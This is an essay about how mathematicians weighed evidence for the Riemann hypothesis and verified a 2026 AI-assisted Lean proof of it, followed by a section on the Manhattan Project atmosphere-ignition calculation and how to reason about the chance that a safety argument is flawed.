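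A different random model describes the zeros themselves. In 1972 the number theorist Hugh Montgomery told the physicist Freeman Dyson about a formula he had found for the spacing of the zeros. Dyson recognized it from the theory of random matrices, which physicists use to model the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. In this model, zeros are rarely close together. If they fell independently at random, about 22% of the gaps would be less than a quarter of the average, but the matrix model predicts under 2%. Andrew Odlyzko later computed millions of zeros at great heights, and their spacing matched the matrix model closely. The match also suggested why the hypothesis might be true. The levels in these models are always real numbers, so if the zeros came from a similar object, they would have to be on the line, but nobody had found such an object.

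### The doubters

J. E. Littlewood, who had proved that the prime count eventually overtakes li(x), wrote in 1962 that he believed the Riemann hypothesis was false. In 2003 the number theorist Aleksandar Ivić collected reasons for doubt in *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*.

One reason was that the hypothesis sometimes comes close to failing. Near height 7,005, two zeros are so close together that the real-valued function barely crosses 0 between them. If it had turned back just before reaching 0, the hypothesis would have been false. Derrick Lehmer found this pair in 1956, and people have since found many like it. David Farmer replied to Ivić and others in 2022 that random matrices produce close pairs too. His reply fits Lehmer's pair. The gap is about 1/24 of the average, and the matrix model predicts one gap that small in every 12,000 or so, so finding one among the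 first 7,000 zeros is not surprising.

Ivić also pointed to functions that resemble ζ but have zeros off the line. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn constructed one in 1936. It has the same kind of mirror symmetry as ζ and infinitely many zeros on the line, but it also has others off it, the first at a height of about 86. The example showed that symmetry alone is not enough to make the hypothesis true. It was not evidence that ζ itself has zeros off the line, because unlike ζ, the function is not a product over the primes.

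His best argument was that some of the quantities that could push a zero off the line grow so slowly that computing even 12 trillion zeros might not show how those quantities typically behave. This was a sound objection to relying on the list of zeros, but it didn't weaken the evidence from finite arithmetic or from the spacing of the zeros. Someone who weighed all this in 2020 should probably have been very confident of the hypothesis, though less so than of Goldbach's conjecture, because the chance of a late failure is much easier to estimate for Goldbach's.

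### Building on an assumption

Mathematicians used the hypothesis without waiting for a proof. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, thousands of published results assume it. Many assume the generalized version, which makes the same claim about the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to ζ and describe, for example, how primes are distributed among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. In 1997, four mathematicians proved that if the generalized hypothesis is true, every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott proved this without the assumption in 2013.

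If the hypothesis had been false, all these proofs would have failed, but many of the theorems would probably still have been true. In one famous case, mathematicians had proved a result under both assumptions. Gauss had conjectured that a number called the class number, which measures how badly unique factorization fails, grows without limit in a certain family of number systems. Erich Hecke showed that this follows from the generalized hypothesis, and in 1934 Heilbronn completed a proof that it also follows if that hypothesis is false.

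The damage would also have depended on how far the stray zeros were from the line. By October 2026 AI had proved that any stray zeros of ζ were at most 3/8 away from it, and Aaronson writes that this result already had most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have. Much of the risk was therefore gone a month before Alpöge's announcement.

Throughout, authors kept the words "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" in their theorems. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn wanted this kind of labelling, and it worked well here because everyone knew that the hypothesis was unproved. Number theorists were confident enough to spend years on results that depended on it, but they still kept the label. We would expect this if good evidence is enough for belief but the public record needs proof.

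### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no written proof. Volunteers counted 175,187 files in the archive, with about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. It is nearly seven times as long as Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Someone reading one line every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than five years to finish it. Alpöge joked in the note that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) gives the real figure as 60,000 in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

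Bartosz Naskręcki's online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts. The first, by far the hardest, shows that a certain weighted sum over primes never rises much above √x throughout some very long stretches of numbers. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line would push the sum higher than that somewhere in those stretches, so no such zero exists. The third rules out zeros to the left of the line, because the zeros have mirror symmetry and each one on the left would have a partner on the right.

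The hard part of the proof adapts a method from the related result that mathematicians had already proved. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a simpler way to count solutions of equations like the one above, by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts as m zeros, there can be at most d/m solutions. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros. Maier reports that Claude supplied the decisive idea of imitating them with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. So the analogy helped mathematicians find the method as well as predict the answer.

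### What each check rules out

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published a post on his Xena blog with four questions to ask about any large body of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as criteria for certifying the proof.

| Question | What people did | Doubt it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib | The theorem might not be the Riemann hypothesis |
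| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Files might be missing, or the author might have misreported the result |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with a clean copy that depends only on Mathlib | The code might have redefined a term to make the theorem easy |
| Is the proof valid? | Several independent checkers ran on the exported proof | The usual checker might have a bug, or hidden code might interfere with it |

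The statement was already public in Mathlib, so nobody could have adapted it to suit this proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. It is also short: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1 (where ζ has no value), then the real part of s is 1/2. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions needed more care because they came with the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that changing one strict inequality to ≥ would make them false, since some of these functions have harmless zeros with real part 0.

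Compiling a formal proof can take a lot of memory. Buzzard's own computer had run out when he tried to compile the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend him a much larger one. For the Riemann hypothesis, nobody had to rely on the company's machines. This independence mattered because Alpöge made his announcement the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut.

Doubts about the checker were reasonable too. In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. Lean accepted it. Lean's creator explains in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, that the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every step. An unrelated bug also let it past a slightly out-of-date version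 of an independent checker. It worked only because it sent material straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's earlier checks. Maier notes that some of the Riemann code also bypasses those checks, which makes the use of several kernels an important safeguard.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision. Although the same AI found Alpöge's proof and wrote a program that accepted it, Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, and other checkers that Claude had not written also accepted Alpöge's proof. A false theorem would have had to get past all of them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, put the chance that "anything is fishy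 here" at approximately zero.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. Rubinstein confirmed that the shorter version proves the same five theorems and that six kernels accept it. It rewrites the same argument, so it is not the independent second proof that Morris Hirsch asked for. But it is over 200 times shorter than the original, so many more people can check it, and someone could conceivably read it.

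### A proof that an expert had read

Another proof of the generalized hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page proof over many years without AI. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that the number theorist Brian Conrad had studied it for months and that it was "so far looking good".

According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. About ninety people and their AI agents then translated the argument into Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that they found 293 statements false as printed, and that the whole proof rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis.

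A leading expert had spent months on the readable proof without finding the fatal step, and nobody had read the proof that turned out to be correct. After this, it is hard to argue that a human reader gives more assurance of truth than a formal check does. Two proofs can't show that machines always check proofs better than people do, though, and Vakil had said plainly that the checking was unfinished.

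A formal check gives this assurance only for what the computer checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI paper on fluid flow does not correspond to the argument in the paper. In such a case, the theorem can be true even if the written argument is wrong. Alpöge avoided this problem by not publishing a written argument, but anyone who tries to explain his proof will face it.

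### How far people understand it

On 20 November, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had understood them, and put the Riemann proof last (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He expected understanding it to take some time, but thought it would help to have a human author to ask.

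Explanations appeared almost at once. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide, and later produced a 45-page outline of the shorter version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State wrote a 73-page account, stating which steps were taken on trust. By early December the number theorist Jack Thorne was lecturing on the proof to an overflowing theatre in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

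The written accounts tend to leave the same bound unproved. Rubinstein's guide derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a sum over primes, then reduces that bound to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation and says that it leaves out the key arithmetic bound. So within two weeks people could explain why the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, but they still depended on Lean for the bound itself.

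### Knowing that and knowing why

Buzzard did not doubt that the theorem was true, but McBurnett quotes him as saying, a few days after the announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

On most accounts of knowledge, people who followed the checks know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Their belief even meets Martin Smith's strict condition for justification, because if the hypothesis turned out to be false, everyone would rightly expect to find an explanation for why several programs by different people had all accepted an invalid proof. Trillions of zeros on the line could not meet that condition, because a stray zero much higher up might have been a fluke. Kenny Easwaran's requirement is harder to meet, because although any expert can repeat the check without trusting Alpöge, none has been convinced by going through the steps of the proof.

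A number theorist who understood why the proof works could say which features of the primes it depends on, predict which other functions it works for, and see what would go wrong for a function like Davenport and Heilbronn's. She might find that the chain of theta lifts is essential, or that it hides a simpler idea. Alpöge expects the argument to become much shorter. Mathematicians may therefore come to understand it, so it is a poor example of a truth that people can never understand. The four colour theorem is a better example, because after fifty years of work its proof still involves a long list of cases.

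The events also partly tested Yehuda Rav's fear that an oracle would end mathematics. On 20 November mathematicians received something close to an oracle's answer, and many spent the following days trying to find out why it was correct.

### What a proof is worth when nobody understands it

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge and understanding. The earlier cases support the claim that it isn't necessary. Euler's product for the sine taught mathematicians a great deal before anyone could justify it, and Enriques's work anticipated Grothendieck's despite its gaps. The claim that correctness isn't sufficient is harder to accept here. On the day the proof was certified, every theorem that assumed only the hypotheses Alpöge had proved became unconditional, though nobody understood the new proof.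 Weatherall and Wolfson could answer that the value lies in knowing the theorem, and that the proof was only a means to that knowledge. But then a proof's correctness can be enough to give us something valuable, at least when as much depends on the theorem as it does here. An unreadable machine proof of Goldbach's conjecture would give us much less, because much less depends on that conjecture.

Tao (2026) had considered this situation three months earlier in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. He begins with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and keeps finding it inadequate. The solutions have to be correct, so someone must verify them. A verified proof may be unreadable, so someone must explain it. Other mathematicians then have to absorb the explanation, and eventually the result should reach textbooks with the right proof instead of the first one. While proofs were scarce, the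 person who found one usually did much of this other work too, so rewarding proofs also rewarded that work. AI can now produce proofs much faster than people can absorb them. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining, refereeing and reorganizing.

He cites the mathematician David Bessis, who argued in April 2026 that mathematics needs to move away from a "theorem economy" based mainly on producing proofs. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whom McBurnett quotes, compare mathematicians to a city that uses gold as money and is visited by strangers who can make gold. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations". Thurston asked for much the same in 1994, out of fairness to people who explained things well, but the change is more urgent if finding proofs stops being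 a scarce skill.

Tao doubts that AI can do the explaining too. He thinks AI often writes proofs that explain trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly, and he worries that even a very polished proof could be hard to learn from. As a student he filled the margins of a difficult paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and by struggling with such papers he came to understand how Bourgain thought. Readers can often tell from an awkward passage where the author found the problem hard, and an AI may smooth such passages away.

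An AI proof can also make a problem less useful to people. In a September post about the equations of fluid flow, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution might "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. The answer to that problem would have changed little in practice, so much of its value lay in the ideas people might develop while trying to solve it. The same could be true of the Riemann hypothesis, now that nobody can be the first to prove it.

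Tao says that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. His rule of thumb is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it. This seems a sensible rule for journals, but applying it to the release of any proof would have done harm in this case. Alpöge could not have given such a talk on 20 November, but because he released the code, other people had shortened, mapped and begun to explain it within a week.

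Thomas Hales, however, wrote in October 2026 that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". On this view, certainty is worth having even if understanding never comes. A programmer who uses Miller's test to find primes needs the generalized hypothesis to be true but may never need to know why. Certainty also helps people who want to understand, because they can study Alpöge's argument without fearing that it will collapse after years of work, as Masullo's did. Hales and Tao need not disagree about this, because Tao's proposals are about what to reward, and they include verification.

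People who value understanding often add that it is useful, because mathematicians must understand one proof to find the next. The Riemann hypothesis already challenges this argument. Alpöge's proof does not cover the hypothesis's extension to the zeta functions of number fields. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom extended the method to whole families of these fields within ten days, subject to three published theorems that it had not formalized. No one could yet explain the original proof from beginning to end. If AI systems can keep extending proofs in this way, human understanding will be less necessary for progress, and mathematicians will have to defend it more as something they want for its own sake.

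## Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere? Weighing an argument that cannot be tested

In the summer of 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, Edward Teller suggested to a group of physicists at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might start a runaway reaction in the air and destroy all life on Earth. They had no safe way to test this. A bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium to explode, so they could not try a small one first. They had to rely on a calculation that included quantities nobody had measured.

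### The calculation

Air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei repel one another because they are positively charged, but in very hot air some collide fast enough to fuse, which releases energy. Teller worried that this energy would heat the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, and so on without end. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells Compton's later account, in which the two men also worried about the hydrogen in the oceans.

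Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely. But as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule it out. Compton and Oppenheimer had concluded that they needed experiments.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report of August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Trinity. The wartime calculations were probably similar. The report compares the rate at which fusion supplies energy with the rate at which the air loses it. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass some of their energy to electrons, and the electrons give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. If the air loses energy faster than it gains it, the reaction dies out.

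Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger where they were unsure. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough, and that every fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts, about a tenth of what a splitting plutonium nucleus releases. Even then, energy losses always exceeded gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, is in the thousands at lower temperatures but falls to about 1.6 at roughly 120 billion degrees.

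The Trinity bomb could not have heated enough air to that temperature; if it could, a margin of 1.6 would be alarming. The particles that carry most of the energy from fusion travel about 57 metres through air, so they would escape from a much smaller ball of hot air instead of keeping it hot. Heating a ball with a radius of 57 metres to 120 billion degrees would take as much energy as splitting every nucleus in more than 1,000 tonnes of plutonium. The Trinity bomb split roughly one kilogram, and at most 1% of its energy could have gone into heating the nuclei in the air, so it was about 100 million times too weak.

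There were two reasons to think the air would not ignite, and they depended on different facts. The comparison of energy gains and losses required a limit on how readily nitrogen fuses. The argument about size required only the energy of the bomb and the distance that particles travel in air, both of which physicists knew much better. Even so, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller conceded that "some other less simple mode of burning" might be possible. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

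Bethe (1946) called the concern "very well taken" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates, but did not tell the experimenters directly why the rates were needed. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. These measurements are better evidence for the calculation than the world's survival after Trinity, because nobody would have been left to record the result if the atmosphere had ignited.

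Popular accounts often put the risk at three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces this figure to the novelist Pearl Buck, who was reporting what Compton had told her. The 1946 report gives a safety factor, which is a ratio of two rates, but no probability. A ratio of 1.6 makes it almost certain that the reaction will die out if both rates are known to within 1%, but it is little reassurance if either could be wrong by a factor of two.

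### Checking the arithmetic

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who ran the computing machines at Los Alamos, recalled in 1998 that a physicist had asked him to check some arithmetic shortly before the Trinity test. When Hamming learned that it concerned the chance of igniting the atmosphere, he decided to check it himself. The next day he told the physicist that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he could not vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen because no one had done experiments at the energies involved. The physicist replied that he had asked him to check only the arithmetic. A friend told Hamming not to worry, because no one would ever blame him.

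Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. Hamming had checked part of the argument's validity. A proof assistant could have checked all of it, but that would still have shown only that if nitrogen fuses no more readily than assumed, and no other process matters, then the air loses energy faster than it gains it.

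A mathematical theorem depends on assumptions too, but mathematicians can write down everything its proof assumes. A physicist has to assume that the list of relevant processes is complete, and no derivation from the list can show that it is.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, divide the possible mistakes in a scientific argument into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, the model may apply it badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model by deciding which planets to include, and then calculates the path. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation mistake in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

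Suppose the theory is 99.9% likely to be adequate, the model 99% likely to be adequate if the theory is, and the calculation 99% likely to be correct. The chance of at least one mistake is then 2.1%. A perfect check of the calculation lowers this to 1.1%, and checking the calculation again cannot lower it further.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the bomb's designers expected 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, and the fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. The wind had also changed, and it carried the fallout over inhabited islands (Wellerstein, 2014, *Castle Bravo at 60*). Many islanders suffered lasting harm to their health. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat fell ill and one died, though people still disagree about whether the radiation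 or the medical treatment killed him.

Ord and colleagues use the test as an example of a bad model, and Wellerstein explains the result the same way. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers supposedly assumed that only lithium-6 would react, but lithium-7 reacted too and supplied the extra energy. This explanation appears in popular histories and in Los Alamos's internal documents.

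In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, two Los Alamos scientists, Bates and Chadwick (2024), report that lithium-7 contributed little to the explosion in their modern simulations of the bomb. At their request, colleagues at the Livermore laboratory repeated the work with Livermore's own programs and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, but they think we may never fully understand why the calculations were wrong.

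The lithium story was easy to believe because scientists really had underestimated how often fast neutrons turn lithium-7 into tritium, a fusion fuel. In March 1954 a published estimate was less than a sixth of the one Los Alamos reached by July. But only a simulation of the explosion can show how much this mistake affected the yield. Bates and Chadwick don't print their detailed calculations, so their result is hard for outsiders to check, but it is still much better evidence than a plausible story that people had repeated for decades.

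Castle Bravo therefore still shows that experts can get an important prediction badly wrong when they have every reason to be careful, though it is no longer evidence that they left out a reaction. An error of the same size in one of the rates would have eliminated Teller's 1.6 margin but would hardly have mattered against the factor of 100 million.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The authors of the report might have made a mistake they don't know about, so a reader has to consider both cases. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

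P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The first term is then about one in a billion, and the second is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

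The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. This table keeps the other two numbers the same.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw in most research. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten in a thousand biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. George Bergman's reviews suggest that serious errors are common in mathematics papers too.

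The same reasoning applied to the Miller–Rabin test, where a computer fault was far more likely than an error by the test itself. It also makes some published risk figures almost meaningless. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of such a figure being wrong is much larger than the figure itself. If the argument had a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flaw left a one in a million chance of disaster, the true risk would be 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times Mangano's figure.

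### A number nobody can measure

One objection is that nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues agreed that this is the hardest number to estimate, but replied that rough limits can be enough. For the collider, they supposed that people would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance of destroying it would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and wanted more work on the question.

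This was a fair reason to ask for more work but little reason to think that the collider was dangerous, because a flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence without adding a reason to expect disaster. The missing number should therefore be close to whatever a well-informed person would believe without the argument, which varies widely between cases. Teller had described a specific process that could, in principle, burn the air, whereas nobody has described how dropping a pencil could destroy the world. Ord and colleagues use the pencil example to answer the complaint that their reasoning would forbid everything. They say that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster.

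A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure, but a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by much more. Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's figure at face value, the remaining 10% raises the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

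### Arguments that can fail together

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the risk from a flaw in the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if both depend on a premise that has a one in 2,000 chance of being false, the chance that both are flawed is at least one in 2,000, or 500 times higher, no matter how different they look. Euler's decimals were good support for his sum of inverse squares because he had calculated them without using the doubtful step in his derivation.

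Repeated observations can share an error too. For more than 30 years biologists counted 48 human chromosomes, although there are 46. Similarly, the many books and documents that blamed lithium-7 for Castle Bravo may be little better evidence than one of them alone if they all repeated the same story.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three layers. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first argued that, according to several physical theories, any tiny black hole would quickly evaporate. They then argued that if it did not, it would probably also keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would make similar black holes, and charged ones would get stuck in the Earth, so the Earth's survival would show that they were harmless. Finally, they argued that if the black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs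 and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, long before those stars reached the ages astronomers observe. The last argument is especially useful because it relies on observations of stars instead of a theory of how black holes evaporate.

The safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, relied on an estimate that the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. With a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however rare survival is. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion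 per year. The argument was flawed but its conclusion held up, as with Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem.

### Many weak arguments or one strong one

Outside mathematics, people often have several weak arguments and no strong one. Jonah Sinick, who defended Euler's confidence in his sum, used to look for a single strong argument on every important question, but found his opinions kept changing as new evidence arrived. In 2013 he argued that it is usually better to rely on many weak arguments, if they are independent.

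Sinick's example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises a student's future earnings. He gave six arguments for it. For instance, graduates in these subjects earn more, and many well-paid jobs need mathematical skills. Each argument has a reasonable reply, such as that people who choose these subjects might have earned more anyway. Sinick supposed that each reply had a 50% chance of defeating its argument. If the replies were independent, all six would succeed only about 1.6% of the time. They overlapped somewhat, so he settled on about 90% confidence in the claim.

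The 1.6% is not the chance that the claim is false, because an argument can survive its reply and still be weak evidence. A clearer approach is to ask how much each argument should change the odds. If you start at even odds and six independent arguments each double them, you reach 64 to 1, or 98.5%. If all six reflect a single underlying fact, together they may justify only one doubling, to 2 to 1, or 67%.

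Sinick considered this the most serious weakness of his method. In his example, an investor notices that a sector is growing, that colleagues like it, that a particular company looks good and that impressive people are joining it, but all four could be effects of the same bubble.

Readers raised other problems. It is much easier to invent weak arguments for something you want to believe than to invent a rigorous one. People also hear more arguments for whatever their friends think. And a list hides how the arguments fit together. If a conclusion depends on five claims all being true, good evidence against one of them should count for a great deal, but on a list it looks like one small point among many.

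Igniting the atmosphere required both a high enough rate of fusion and a large enough volume of very hot air, so a good argument against either was enough to rule it out. A long list of reasons to fear the bomb would not have made up for the missing factor of 100 million.

Sinick replied that people should collect arguments on both sides and also look for strong ones. He suggested asking what the world would be like if the claim were true, making four to eight independent predictions, and checking them. This is an improvement because checking predictions can show that the claim is wrong. Euler made this kind of check when he used his incorrect series to calculate the logarithm of 9. It doesn't solve the problem of shared causes, though, since a bubble would have made all four of the investor's predictions come true.

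### When to ask for proof

Mathematicians can usually wait for a proof. Leaving Goldbach's conjecture open does no serious harm, and people who want to use an unproved statement can state it as an assumption. Proofs are sometimes available, and a pattern like Mertens's can hold in every case anyone checks and still be false. Under these conditions, it is reasonable to insist on proof before calling something a theorem.

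A decision about a physical risk is different because waiting is also a choice and may do harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which is mainly about the risks of artificial intelligence, argues that in such cases people have to use rough and disputed probabilities because there is nothing better. It compares the problem to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working, but they had no large statistical trials to support them. NASA launched anyway, and all seven people on board died. Robert Lund, a manager at the company, later testified that he and his colleagues had tried to prove the boosters would not work, and could not.

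The engineers had good evidence of danger, and a delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of seven lives. Treating the lack of proof as a reason to launch meant ignoring that evidence. Demanding a mathematical proof that a bomb can't ignite the air would be just as unreasonable, since any such proof would need premises about nitrogen that only experiments can support.

Compton and Oppenheimer made a better demand in 1942 when they asked for experiments, because they had identified the untested premise and a measurement could have satisfied them. In 1946, before the first underwater nuclear test, the physicist Percy Bridgman raised a broader worry, that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what might happen in such new territory. No single measurement could settle that worry, but it was still a good reason to ask for several independent arguments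 and for critics whose job was to find what the others had missed.
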